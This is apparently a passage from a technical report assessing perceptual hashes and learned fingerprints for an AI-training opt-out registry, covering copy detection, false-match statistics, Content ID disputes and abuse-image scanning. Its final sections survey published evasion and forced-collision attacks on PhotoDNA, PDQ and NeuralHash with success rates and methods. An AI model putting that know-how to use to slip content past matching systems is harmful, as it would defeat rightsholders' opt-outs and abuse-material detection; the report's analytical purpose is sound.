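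Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, found that severe crops and pictures placed on top of unrelated ones were the hardest cases. Entries that compared regions of pictures did much better on these than entries that compressed each picture into a single description. Each additional edit also hurt matching more than the one before, and real copies often combine several edits, as when a site shrinks a picture, crops it and adds a caption. Some entries handled most edits well but failed on rotations or vertical flips, probably because their developers had not trained them on those edits.

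Copy detection has since improved. The matcher in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) finds 83.9% of copies when set so that one in ten of its reported matches is wrong, slightly more than an earlier system that combined 33 models. A registry would need far fewer false matches, and at a stricter setting the matcher would find fewer copies.

### What the better methods cost

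In the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, learned methods handled crops far better than hashes did. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model, and SSCD is a network trained for copy detection. The storage figures below follow from the size of each code.

| Method | Storage per million images | Right original first after the 70% crop | Copies detected over all 35 edits, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
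| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | 8 MB | 12% | 43% |
| PDQ | 32 MB | 0% | 50% |
| DINOv2, small version | 1.5 GB | 91% | 61% |
| SSCD | 2 GB | 98% | 71% |

Storage on this scale is affordable, and a graphics processor computes either learned description in under 3 milliseconds, so a single processor could process a billion pictures in about a month. The search is harder because the software must compare long lists of numbers instead of short codes. Developers trained the strongest copy detectors on the challenge's data, which is licensed for non-commercial use only. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore do not count these detectors as available to a commercial service, though they do count DINOv2.

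Nearly all the methods did poorly on collages. When Kazempourradi and colleagues placed a registered picture at half size on another photograph, the best method found 58% of the copies, the best commercially usable method found 21%, and the hashes found none. When they placed it in a screenshot template, the best method found 18%. A single description of a whole image cannot reliably match a registered picture that fills only part of that image.

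Using SIFT local features to confirm the candidates that DINOv2 had found did not improve detection, which stayed at 61%. This second check can reject a wrong candidate, but it can't recover a copy that the first search missed.

Other tests of learned hashes give much better results. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight of them on compression, cropping, rotation and similar edits, and on average the hashes missed between 0% and 0.8% of the copies. SSCD missed 0.5%, compared with 29% in the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues. But Kazempourradi and colleagues included collages and very severe crops, and set a threshold for a registry of about 100,000 pictures, while Sun and colleagues used each hash's own matching rule. One of the eight hashes missed nothing only because it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures.

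People who build AI training sets already combine methods that need little computation with methods that need more. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, first removes duplicates with pHash, which finds recompressed and resized copies. It then uses SSCD to find copies with flips, large crops, colour shifts or watermarks. Developers who can do this could run a similar search against a registry if it stored the right kind of code, but ISCC registries store only the kind that needs little computation.

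### Sound recordings

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested audio, using 1,000 registered clips of music and speech and 20 edits. These included raising the pitch by two semitones, changing the tempo by 10% and cutting out excerpts of 5 or 10 seconds. Chromaprint detected 70.4% of the edited copies at a threshold that falsely matches 1% of unregistered recordings. That average covers edits from MP3 compression to a simulated re-recording, so it does not show how Chromaprint did on any one edit.

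Judging by their design, Chromaprint should match short excerpts better than the ISCC's 64-bit audio code. Chromaprint keeps its numbers in order, so software can slide an excerpt along the full recording until the two line up, which the ISCC code doesn't allow because it keeps no such sequence. In the test, a Chromaprint fingerprint took up about 7,000 bits, so the ability to find excerpts requires roughly a hundred times the storage.

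A change of pitch should harm both Chromaprint and the ISCC's audio code, because it shifts every note. The effect of a change in tempo is less clear. If someone slows a 30-second clip by 10%, it ends more than three seconds late, so Chromaprint's numbers line up only briefly at any one position. The ISCC's majority vote does not depend on the order of the numbers, so it may be less affected. These expectations are based on the codes' designs, and a music registry should test them before relying on either code.

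### Text

For text, the MinHash formula 32 × (1 − *J*), where *J* measures the overlap between two texts, predicts the distance between their fingerprints without a test. Individual results vary by about three bits around the predicted distance.

| Change to a long article | *J* | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| One five-letter word replaced in every 100 characters | 0.71 | 9 bits |
| Menus and comments add half the article's length | 0.67 | 11 bits |
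| Only three quarters of the article remains | 0.75 | 8 bits |
| Only half remains | 0.50 | 16 bits |
| Thorough paraphrase or translation | about 0 | 32 bits |

With a threshold of 8 bits, light copy-editing would often lose the match. So would a crawler that saves a page's menus and comments along with the article, even if the article itself is unchanged. Losses from copy-editing are hard to avoid, but a developer can reduce those from the extra text by extracting the article before computing the code, as long as the registry's contributors extract it the same way.

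### Copies that are also new works

A missed match is an error only if the lookup should have succeeded. If the blog turns the harbour picture black and white, the result is still the photographer's picture, and a fingerprint should match it. PhotoDNA does this. In a collection of 160,000 images, Steinebach found a colour photograph and its black-and-white version at a distance of only 50. A painter who uses the photograph as a guide to the view but composes the scene afresh has made a new work, and so has another photographer who takes a picture from the same quay. A fingerprint should not apply the first photographer's refusal to either work. The organisers of the 2021 challenge also counted a second photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle as a false match.

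A reasonable rule is that a fingerprint should match as long as part of the original picture, recording or wording is present, and should stop matching when only the subject, style or facts remain. Learned methods make this rule harder to apply because they tolerate larger changes. Kazempourradi and colleagues looked up 216 edited copies of recoloured or remounted versions of registered product photographs. SSCD matched 139 of them to the registered photograph, PDQ 31 and pHash 3. The 139 matches are successes only if the owner regards a recoloured version as the same picture, which can't be determined from the pixels.

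Collages and translations each combine new work with someone else's existing work. A collage that includes the harbour picture is a new work by another artist, but it still contains the photographer's. A match should therefore apply only to that region and not give her control of the whole collage, so the software has to report where the match lies, which a single code for the whole image can't do. A translator is the author of a translated novel's wording, while the original novelist keeps rights in the story and the original text. A fingerprint of the wording won't match across the two books, so only a record that names both can connect them.

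## False matches between unrelated content

A registry can also attach the photographer's refusal to an unrelated picture. The rate of such chance matches is easiest to calculate for an ideal hash, which would give unrelated pictures codes as random as a series of coin tosses.

### What chance alone produces

Two random 64-bit codes differ in 32 bits on average, but now and then two of them come out close together. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns of agreement and difference, all equally likely. The number of patterns with exactly *k* differences is C(64, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64. The chance *q* that two random codes fall within a match threshold *t* is therefore:

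*q* = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2⁶⁴

With a threshold of 8, the sum in brackets is about 5.13 billion and *q* is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 3.6 billion. Looking up one picture in a registry the size of CommonsDB, with 6.6 million records, involves 6.6 million comparisons, so the expected number of false matches per lookup is 6.6 million × *q*, or about 0.0018. A developer who looked up a billion pictures would get about 1.8 million false matches.

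Real Image-Codes would produce more false matches than this even if they were as random as their design allows. Half of their 64 bits are ones, and the bit for overall brightness is 1 in practically every photograph. These constraints reduce the number of possible codes from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to about 9 × 10¹⁷, and random codes from the smaller set are close together more often. At a threshold of 8, *q* rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

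The threshold of 8 is only an example. The table gives the expected number of false matches in a billion lookups against 6.6 million records at several thresholds.

| Match threshold | Random 64-bit codes | Random codes that follow the Image-Code's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 1,700 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 million | 8.3 million |
| 10 | 66 million | 255 million |
| 12 | 1.5 billion | 5.1 billion |

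Raising the threshold by two bits multiplies false matches by 20 to 120. At a threshold of 12, the average picture would match at least one unrelated record. Doubling the number of records in the registry doubles the number of false matches. With a billion records and a threshold of 8, random codes would produce more than one false match in every four lookups.

The same calculation gives far fewer false matches for 256-bit codes. A threshold of 32 bits is the same share of the code as 8 bits out of 64, but the chance that two random 256-bit codes fall within it is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁷. A billion lookups against 6.6 million records would almost certainly produce no false matches. Even at a threshold of 78 bits, random 256-bit codes would produce fewer false matches than random 64-bit codes do at a threshold of 8.

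### How many of the matches are real

Whether 1.8 million false matches is a lot depends on how many real ones there are. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 among the developer's billion is a copy of a registered work. There are then a million real copies, and even if the system recognises every one of them, only about 35% of its matches are right. If it misses half of the copies because somebody cropped or otherwise edited them, the figure drops to 21%. The general formula, for a system that misses nothing, is:

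share of matches that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *N* × *q*)

Here *p*, the base rate, is the share of looked-up pictures that are registered, and *N* is the number of records. If one picture in ten is registered, 98% of matches are right, even with the same hash, threshold and registry. A match is therefore much more reliable when a developer is checking a picture agency's archive, where many works may be registered, than when the pictures come from a general web crawl. A registry's operators can't give users a single figure for how far to trust a match, because they don't know what those users are looking up.

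### Distances between real pictures

Many real photographs have similar layouts, such as a bright sky above dark ground or one object in the middle of a plain background. McKeown and Buchanan measured how this affects the codes by comparing each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, about 50 million comparisons in total.

| Hash | Length | Average distance | Standard deviation | Closest pair | Random code with a similar spread |
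|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 bits | 50.0% | 3.2% | 10 bits | 243 bits |
| pHash | 64 bits | 49.0% | 6.5% | 6 bits | 59 bits |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 49.7% | 6.0% | 5 bits | 69 bits |
| Blockhash | 256 bits | 49.2% | 7.9% | 2 bits | 41 bits |
| Wavehash | 64 bits | 48.5% | 12.4% | 0 bits | 16 bits |

The last column roughly estimates how many random bits each code is equivalent to. It is calculated from the standard deviation of the distance, which for random codes of *n* bits is 1/(2√*n*) of the code's length. PDQ and pHash come close to their full length. Blockhash, which records the average brightness of blocks of the picture, has as many bits as PDQ, but its distances vary as much as those of a random code of about 41 bits, presumably because neighbouring blocks tend to be light or dark together. Wavehash, which uses a different wave transform from pHash, is far too crude for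 a registry.

Average distances don't show the worst cases, in which many pictures share one code. Among the million photographs, 5,527 had the same Wavehash. Three codes from Colourhash, which uses only colours, covered more than 60,000 pictures. With PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash, no more than five pictures shared any one code.

If PDQ codes were random, the closest of 50 million pairs would be about 84 bits apart, so a pair at 10 bits is very unlikely to be a coincidence. McKeown and Buchanan had removed files that were identical bit for bit, but resized copies and second shots of the same scene would have remained, and some of the closest pairs may be of these kinds. They also compared unrelated pictures after applying the same edit to all of them, with 12.5 million comparisons for each edit. After the five edits that add nothing to the picture, such as compression and cropping, the closest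 PDQ pairs were 64 to 76 bits apart. That is closer than expected by chance, but still well above a threshold of 32 bits.

Edits that add something do more harm. When all the pictures had the same black border, the average pHash distance between unrelated ones fell from 31 bits to 27. With the same logo in the corner, it fell only to 30, but at least one pair of different pictures had identical codes. The ISCC's software trims plain borders but can't remove a logo. Pictures from one agency or shop often carry the same logo, so a registry that holds many of them will probably have more false matches than its overall average suggests.

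Even this large test can't confirm the error rate a registry needs. Its fifty million comparisons are fewer than the software would make in eight lookups against 6.6 million records. An error that happens once in a billion comparisons would probably not have appeared.

### Two natural collisions in NeuralHash

Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a post by the computer vision company's co-founder Brad Dwyer, describes a larger test that compared every picture in ImageNet with every other. ImageNet is a dataset of 1.43 million pictures that researchers use to train image classifiers. Researchers had just produced NeuralHash collisions deliberately, and Dwyer wanted to know whether any occurred by accident.

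Dwyer set aside 8,272 exact duplicates and found 595 further pairs with the same 96-bit code. Inspecting them by hand showed that nearly all were correct matches between versions of the same picture that differed in size, watermark or colour balance. Two pairs were false matches, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm. These pictures had plain, single-coloured backgrounds.

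Dwyer reports this as two errors in 2 trillion comparisons, but that figure counts each pair twice, so there were only about 1 trillion distinct pairs. If NeuralHash codes were random, the chance of even one collision among them would have been roughly one in 10¹⁷, so an error rate calculated from code length alone can be far too low. At the measured rate, a billion lookups against 6.6 million records would produce about 13,000 false matches, even though the system accepts only identical codes. Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely, so it could easily be several times higher or lower.

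In its own test, on a similar scale, Apple reported three false matches when it checked 100 million pictures against its database of known abuse images. Dwyer could not find the size of that database. Without it, nobody can convert Apple's result into an error rate per comparison or predict how many false matches a larger database would produce.

### PhotoDNA and the claim of one in a trillion

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children puts PhotoDNA's false match rate at less than one in a trillion. Steinebach advises caution because the center has not published the details and the figure may mix test results with mathematical assumptions. It is also unclear whether the rate is per comparison or per picture checked. If it is per comparison, a billion lookups against 6.6 million records would give up to 6,600 false matches.

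In one of his two tests, Steinebach compared 2,000 cheerleader photographs, or about 2 million pairs. No two different pictures were within a distance of 200. At a threshold of 225, 0.3% of the pictures matched another one, and at 500 about a fifth did. The test is hard because the pictures look alike, but photographs of popular subjects often do too.

For the other test, Steinebach compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with the rest of a collection of 160,000, making about 96 million comparisons. Apart from a photograph and its own black-and-white version, the closest pair was 221 apart and apparently came from a single series of shots. The next closest pairs showed giraffes that had moved their heads between shots. The test therefore produced no false matches at Steinebach's recommended thresholds of 150 to 175.

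Finding no errors in 96 million comparisons is a good result, but it can't support a claim of one in a trillion. When *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. For 96 million comparisons, that limit is about three in 100 million. At that rate, about one lookup in five against 6.6 million records would return a false match. Supporting the center's figure would take about 3 trillion comparisons without an error. Steinebach expects that services checking billions of pictures a day against larger databases may need a stricter threshold than these tests suggest.

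The giraffes also show that "unrelated" is a matter of degree. If the photographer took ten shots of the harbour in a minute and registered one, its fingerprint may well match the other nine. Because she took them all, the error will seldom hurt anyone unless she has licensed one of the others for training. A false match matters more when the similar picture belongs to the second photographer on the quay.

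### What Content ID disputes reveal

Outside the laboratory, the largest body of public figures comes from Content ID, which YouTube uses to compare uploaded videos with reference files from rightsholders. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports the latest totals from YouTube's transparency report. Rightsholders made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. About 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, ended in the uploader's favour.

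The 0.35% figure is not the rate of false matches, because the claimant, not a neutral judge, reviews each dispute. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask for the video's removal, and the claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond. An uploader can therefore win because nobody reviewed the dispute, or lose because the claimant approved its own claim.

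Many uploaders also have little reason to object to a claim. Rightsholders chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of claims in 2025, so it usually stays online and the uploader loses only the advertising income. Other uploaders may fear making things worse. EFF, a US digital rights group, responded to an earlier set of these figures by arguing that ordinary users have neither the time nor the money to press YouTube for changes.

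Disputes also include both matching errors and ownership errors. In 2018, TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* described a German professor who uploaded old, copyright-free classical recordings and received repeated claims. In some cases the software may have confused two performances of the same piece, while in others it may have correctly recognised a recording that the claimant had no rights to. The uploader receives the same notice either way, and the dispute figures don't separate the two.

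An audit avoids some of these problems because the auditors know the right answer in advance. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert report that they privately uploaded several thousand videos to see what Content ID did. Of the videos that should have drawn no claim, 45% drew one, and 45% of those that should have drawn a claim did not. They call the matching technology advanced and blame the wrong claims on copyright trolls, people who claim works they don't own. Their 45% isn't directly comparable to the 0.51% of claims in dispute, because it is a share of uploads that nobody should have claimed, while the 0.51% is a share of all claims, most of which are presumably right. Still, the contrast suggests that many people don't dispute wrong claims.

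YouTube also reported that, in the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of the claims its software made and 0.97% of those rightsholders made by hand. This fits the auditors' view that matching is not the main weakness, but the comparison is uneven because rightsholders make manual claims mostly in difficult cases that the software missed, such as very short excerpts.

Content ID's record on false matches would not apply to an opt-out registry. Only 7,626 approved rightsholders have access to Content ID, and people often upload commercial music to YouTube, so the base rate of real matches is high. A crawler collecting pictures from the whole web would encounter registered works far less often, so a larger share of its matches would be wrong.

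### Scanning for abuse images

Official statistics on image hashes are thinner. An EU law lets messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material and requires the European Commission to report on the technology's progress, including the numbers and ratios of false positives. The *Chat control evaluation report* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, points out that the Commission's own 2025 report calls the available data insufficient to judge whether the law is proportionate.

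Individual companies' figures are hard to interpret. My Privacy Blog, which also opposes the scanning, says that LinkedIn used PhotoDNA to flag 75 accounts in the EU in the second half of 2021 and that reviewers confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases. That would make 59% of the flags wrong, but PhotoDNA's error rate per image scanned could still be very low. Abuse images are probably very rare on a professional network, so even an excellent hash could produce more false matches than real ones there. The figures also don't show why the reviewers rejected the other 44 cases. PhotoDNA may have matched two different pictures, or correctly matched a picture that was in the database by mistake.

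A correct match can also lead to the wrong person. In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, the researcher Vera Wilde reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hijackers had used their accounts to post abuse material, which the software flagged. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

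### What reduces false matches, and at what cost

In theory, the best remedy is a longer code. The extra storage is trivial, but the extra bits help only if they carry new information, and most of Blockhash's don't. The 256-bit Image-Code could have a similar weakness if registries use software like the early Rust version, whose squares of coefficients overlap. Registries also need to adopt longer codes early, because one that has stored only the usual ISCC can't extend its codes without getting the original pictures back from everyone who registered them.

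Tightening the threshold from 8 bits to 4 removes nearly all the false matches between random 64-bit codes, but the system then misses more edited copies. A larger registry also needs a stricter threshold. The strict threshold that Kazempourradi and colleagues used meant a false match in about one lookup in a hundred for their registry. With 6.6 million records, the same threshold would give about two false matches in every three lookups. The registry would have to tighten it, and every method they tested would then find fewer copies than they reported.

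A second check can remove false matches without a stricter threshold. The system looks up the short code first, then compares each candidate using another method. If that method wrongly accepted one false candidate in 1,000, the 1.8 million false matches would fall to about 1,800. Apple planned a similar check, using a separate network on its servers to test every NeuralHash match before a person saw it.

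This calculation assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently, but two similar hashes won't. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which pHash had trouble with patterned pictures and Blockhash with plain backgrounds and smooth gradients. Neither was accurate enough alone to find originals from thumbnails, but combining them looked promising because they had different weaknesses. The ISCC's other units can't serve as the second check, because the blog's copy of the harbour picture matches only on its Image-Code. A learned description such as SSCD could, and it would take up about 13 GB for 6.6 million pictures. The developer would have to compute it only for the candidates. But the registry would need to hold these descriptions from the start, and real copies would have to pass both checks, so the system would miss more of them.

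The last resort is to have people review the matches. With 1.8 million false matches and a million real ones, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 7,900 hours, or more than four working years. The reviewer would also need to see the registered picture, so contributors would have to supply a thumbnail or a link to the original. Some photographers who are refusing AI training may not want to provide a copy.

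Review is more practical if it is reserved for doubtful cases. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, an overview from the technology cooperative Hypha, recommends treating perceptual hashes as a guide, not a definitive indicator. A registry could follow this advice by returning each match's distance and an estimate of how many unrelated records would fall within that distance by chance. The developer could then exclude a picture at distance 0 without further checks and review one at distance 8.

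## Published attacks that avoid a match or force one

An attacker tries to influence the fingerprint, and can test one small change after another and keep whichever does the most harm. Nobody is doing this when the travel blog shrinks the harbour picture, or when two unrelated photographs happen to get similar codes.

Steinebach distinguishes between a hash's robustness and its security, which people often confuse. Robustness is resistance to expected processing, such as scaling or compression, while security is resistance to someone who deliberately targets the algorithm. His PhotoDNA tests measured only robustness. As Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Squint Hard Enough*, PDQ's published specification warns that the hash is not meant to withstand attackers.

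Perceptual hashes are useful because the code changes gradually as the picture changes, but this also makes them vulnerable. An attacker can often tell whether a small change to the picture has moved the code closer to a match or further from one, which is not possible with a cryptographic hash.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An evasion attack on the harbour picture succeeds when the altered copy *x*′ still looks like the original but *d*(*h*(*x*′), *h*(*r*)) > *t*. A collision attack succeeds when an altered picture of, say, a bicycle still looks like a bicycle but its fingerprint is within *t* of the harbour picture's. For a collision, the attacker needs only the harbour picture's fingerprint, not the picture itself. Prokos and colleagues add that an attacker can also cause collisions by altering a picture before it enters the database so that other people's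 pictures will match it.

Avoiding a match is usually easier than forcing one, because an attacker can move the fingerprint away from the original in any direction, but forcing a match requires bringing it close to one particular fingerprint.

Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole algorithm and can calculate how each pixel affects the fingerprint. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the results, which may be the fingerprints themselves or just "match" or "no match".

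### Avoiding a match

In the best-known evasion study, *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye gave the attacker black-box access, unlimited hash computations and knowledge of the threshold. In each of ten rounds, they built a database of 100,000 ImageNet pictures and attacked 1,000 of them. They tested five hashes at three thresholds each: pHash, PDQ, two simpler hashes that compare pixel brightness, and a version of pHash that keeps its coefficients as numbers instead of turning them into bits. Every attack succeeded except on one picture under one of the simpler hashes.

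This test used PDQ thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits out of 256, far looser than a large registry could use. Evasion would have been easier at a stricter threshold, because the attacker would not have had to change the code as much.

Jain and colleagues measured the damage to a picture as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At the loosest thresholds, a change of at most 0.10 was enough to avoid a match for 83.5% of the pictures with pHash and 73.4% with PDQ. They call such changes imperceptible, but 0.10 is about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white, which a viewer would probably notice in a clear sky, though perhaps not in foliage. PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes.

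They also proved a lower limit on how much an attacker must change a picture to avoid a match under the version of pHash that keeps its coefficients. The cosine transform, suitably scaled, never makes a change larger in total, so moving the coefficients by a distance *T* requires changing the 32 × 32 grey picture by at least *T*. At their loosest threshold for this hash, *T* = 1.6, the limit is a typical change of 1.6/32, or 0.05 per pixel. In a separate test on pictures of that size, the black-box attack needed no more than twice the minimum change for 96% of them, so not knowing the algorithm made little difference to the attacker.

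Loosening a system's match threshold forces an attacker to alter a picture more to avoid a match, but it also produces many more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimated the number of false matches on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017, with a database of 100,000 pictures. With pHash, a threshold of 6 bits would produce about 2 million false matches a day, 10 bits about 104 million and 14 bits about 3.3 billion. With a database of 500,000 pictures and the loosest threshold, only 3.4% of the altered pictures still escaped pHash, but almost any picture matched something in the database.

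Adding altered copies to the database wouldn't help much either. When Jain and colleagues attacked 100 pictures 50 times each, the altered copies of each picture differed from each other by roughly as much as the match threshold, so a database that held one altered copy would often miss another.

White-box access makes evasion easier still. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) attacked Apple's NeuralHash on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and changed the code of every one, with differences that are hard to see. A restricted version of the attack altered only about 21 pixels per picture on average and still worked on 98% of them. An attack counted as successful if it changed at least one of the code's 96 bits, which is enough to defeat Apple's design, because it accepts only identical codes, but not a system that tolerates small differences.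 The researchers therefore repeated the unrestricted attack while requiring more bits to change, up to more than half, and it still succeeded every time. As the requirement rose, the average similarity between the original and altered pictures fell only from 0.9999 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

Prokos and colleagues extended the evidence to PhotoDNA, which Jain and colleagues had not tested. Their attacker learned only whether two pictures matched. They show a photograph of a boat that stays recognisable after its code has changed by more than twice their threshold, but this one example does not establish a success rate.

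Newer learned hashes have not solved the problem. Sun and colleagues attacked eight of them in 2026, using photographs and AI-generated pictures. Before they added any defence, white-box evasion succeeded in 98.6% of cases on average and black-box evasion in 20.6%. The black-box figure hides large differences:

| Hash | Black-box evasion | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 73.1% | 100% |
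| NeuralHash | 35.2% | 100% |
| HybridHash | 22.0% | 100% |
| SimDINO | 16.6% | 100% |
| DINOHash | 15.6% | 100% |
| ViT2Hash | 2.3% | 100% |
| C-PDNA | 0% | 94.2% |
| C-PDQ | 0% | 94.7% |

SSCD was the easiest hash to evade with black-box access, although it was by far the best at finding cropped copies in the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues. Tolerance for crops evidently does not make a hash secure. The last two hashes come from *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and were trained to resist attack, but one of them, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the same test. The figures average three strengths of attack, and the strongest visibly degrades the pictures.

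In practice, attackers usually face a service that doesn't reveal its fingerprints. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tested black-box evasion on live image search engines and had moderate success against Google and Yandex. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by well-known security researchers, this kind of attack needs only a limited number of queries, and a change that confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare a picture without ever querying the service that will check it.

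Some evasion requires no knowledge of hashing. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, applied common edits to 1,000 pictures. Rotating a picture by a random angle changed at least 30% of the hash bits in every case for PhotoDNA and PDQ, and in 96% of cases for NeuralHash. Someone willing to accept a tilted picture can therefore avoid a match with an ordinary photo editor. Struppek and colleagues observe that some edits, such as mirroring, are also easy to undo, so the recipient can restore the picture.

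### Forcing a match

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020), an early white-box study of collisions, describes two uses for a forced match. An attacker can disguise a forbidden picture by giving it the code of a harmless one, or pollute a database so that a duplicate-detection system behaves unpredictably.

Struppek and colleagues measured how often an attacker can force a false match in NeuralHash. They computed the codes of 20,580 dog photographs to stand in for a database of forbidden pictures, then altered 10,000 other pictures to match one of them. In 90.8% of cases, the altered picture had exactly the same 96-bit code as a dog photograph. Roboflow had found only two such matches among about a trillion pairs of ordinary pictures, so the false-match rate for ordinary pictures can't be used to estimate an attacker's success rate.

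Struppek and colleagues had the advantage of white-box access, and they made the attack easier by aiming each picture at whichever dog code was already closest. Someone trying to match one particular photograph would have to change more of the picture's code. The altered pictures had an average similarity score of 0.965 with their originals. Most contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

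Prokos and colleagues tried the harder task of forcing a match with a chosen picture, using 30 randomly selected pairs from ImageNet. They ran PhotoDNA and PDQ without using any knowledge of how the hashes work. For PDQ, they reached their match threshold on all 30 pairs. For PhotoDNA, the best version of the attack succeeded on 90% of the pairs and the others on 83% to 87%, though elsewhere in the paper they report 17 out of 30. A run took several hours on a single computer.

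Prokos and colleagues used loose thresholds. Microsoft has not published the ones used in practice, so they set their own at a level that produced no false matches among 157 different pictures. For PDQ this was 90 bits. If PDQ codes were random, a threshold of 90 would match the average picture with about eight unrelated records in a registry of 6.6 million, so no such registry could use it. With more computation, the attack reached a distance of zero for every PDQ pair, but it added heavy visible noise. For PhotoDNA, it brought one pair to less than a fifth of the threshold while degrading the picture only slightly. A strict threshold therefore makes forced matches more visibly distorted, especially with PDQ, but does not rule them out.

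*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports black-box collisions in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) finds several weaknesses in PhotoDNA's design.

### A study that found the hashes hard to attack

Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and concluded that all three are notably robust against black-box attacks. They argue that earlier studies ignored the limits on a real attacker, who must keep the altered picture looking acceptable, cannot make millions of queries to a service, and must change the hash enough to matter. They therefore attacked 100 ImageNet pictures, allowing a typical change of at most 0.10 per pixel and about 5,000 hash computations per picture.

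In their targeted attacks, Madden and colleagues tried to bring a picture's code close to a chosen one. They focused on a distance of at most 10% of the bits, since ordinary edits often move a code by that much. None of their six attack methods succeeded against any of the three hashes at that distance, or at 20% or 30%.

The one apparent exception was NeuralHash at a 40% threshold, where one method succeeded on 43% of the pictures. Madden and colleagues attribute this to codes that were already close, since unrelated NeuralHash codes can differ by as little as 30%. McKeown and Buchanan's measurements partly support this explanation. They imply that about one unrelated pair in 20 would be within 40% without any attack, and that many more would need only a small change. No usable system could set its threshold that loosely.

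Their results on evasion are less reassuring. The table shows how often the best method for each hash succeeded, depending on how much of the code had to change.

| Share of bits that must change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues based their verdict mainly on the 30% row, because most unrelated pictures differ by more than that. But a system with millions of records needs a much stricter threshold to limit chance matches. A 32-bit threshold for PDQ is 12.5% of the code, so the relevant rows are the first two. At that level, evasion often worked with only 5,000 computations, and it did so nearly always against PhotoDNA and usually against NeuralHash.

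The percentages in the PhotoDNA column do not correspond to any known PhotoDNA threshold. Madden and colleagues treated the hash's 144 values as 1,152 separate bits and counted how many differed, whereas systems that use PhotoDNA normally compare the values themselves. The bit count does not track the size of a change, since going from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits of a value and going from 0 to 128 flips only one.

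### Why the studies disagree

PDQ allows the closest comparison, because all three black-box studies tested it.

| Attack on PDQ | Study | Hash computations per picture | Typical change per pixel | Match threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Jain and colleagues | Up to 8 million | At most 0.10 | 90 bits | 73% |
| Evasion | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | At most 0.10 | 77 bits | 1% |
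| Forced match | Prokos and colleagues | About 600,000 | 0.42 | 90 bits | 100% |
| Forced match | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | At most 0.10 | 102 bits | 0% |

The computation figures and the 0.42 are Madden and colleagues' estimates of what the earlier studies used. The two evasion tests permit the same damage and use similar thresholds, so the gap between 73% and 1% is probably due mainly to the number of computations. Madden and colleagues explain that a PDQ code changes somewhat irregularly when the picture changes slightly, which misleads an attacker looking for the right direction. With many more computations, these irregularities average out.

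The visible damage also differs for forced matches. A typical change of 0.42 would ruin most pictures, so the 100% success rate is for pictures that a person would recognise as tampered with. That matters only if a person looks at them, because software that checks a billion pictures overnight would not notice the damage.

A limit of a few thousand computations makes sense when a secret hash runs on a company's server, where the company can count queries and block anyone who sends too many, but not when the hash runs on the attacker's own computer. Madden and colleagues say they could test only a limited number of pictures and queries because their copies of the hashes ran slowly, so their limit came partly from their equipment.

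They also argue that an evader needs a targeted attack, because changing a picture's code to avoid one record might accidentally make it match another. Jain and colleagues tested this and found that, at reasonable thresholds, very few altered pictures matched a different record, so an evader rarely needs a targeted attack.

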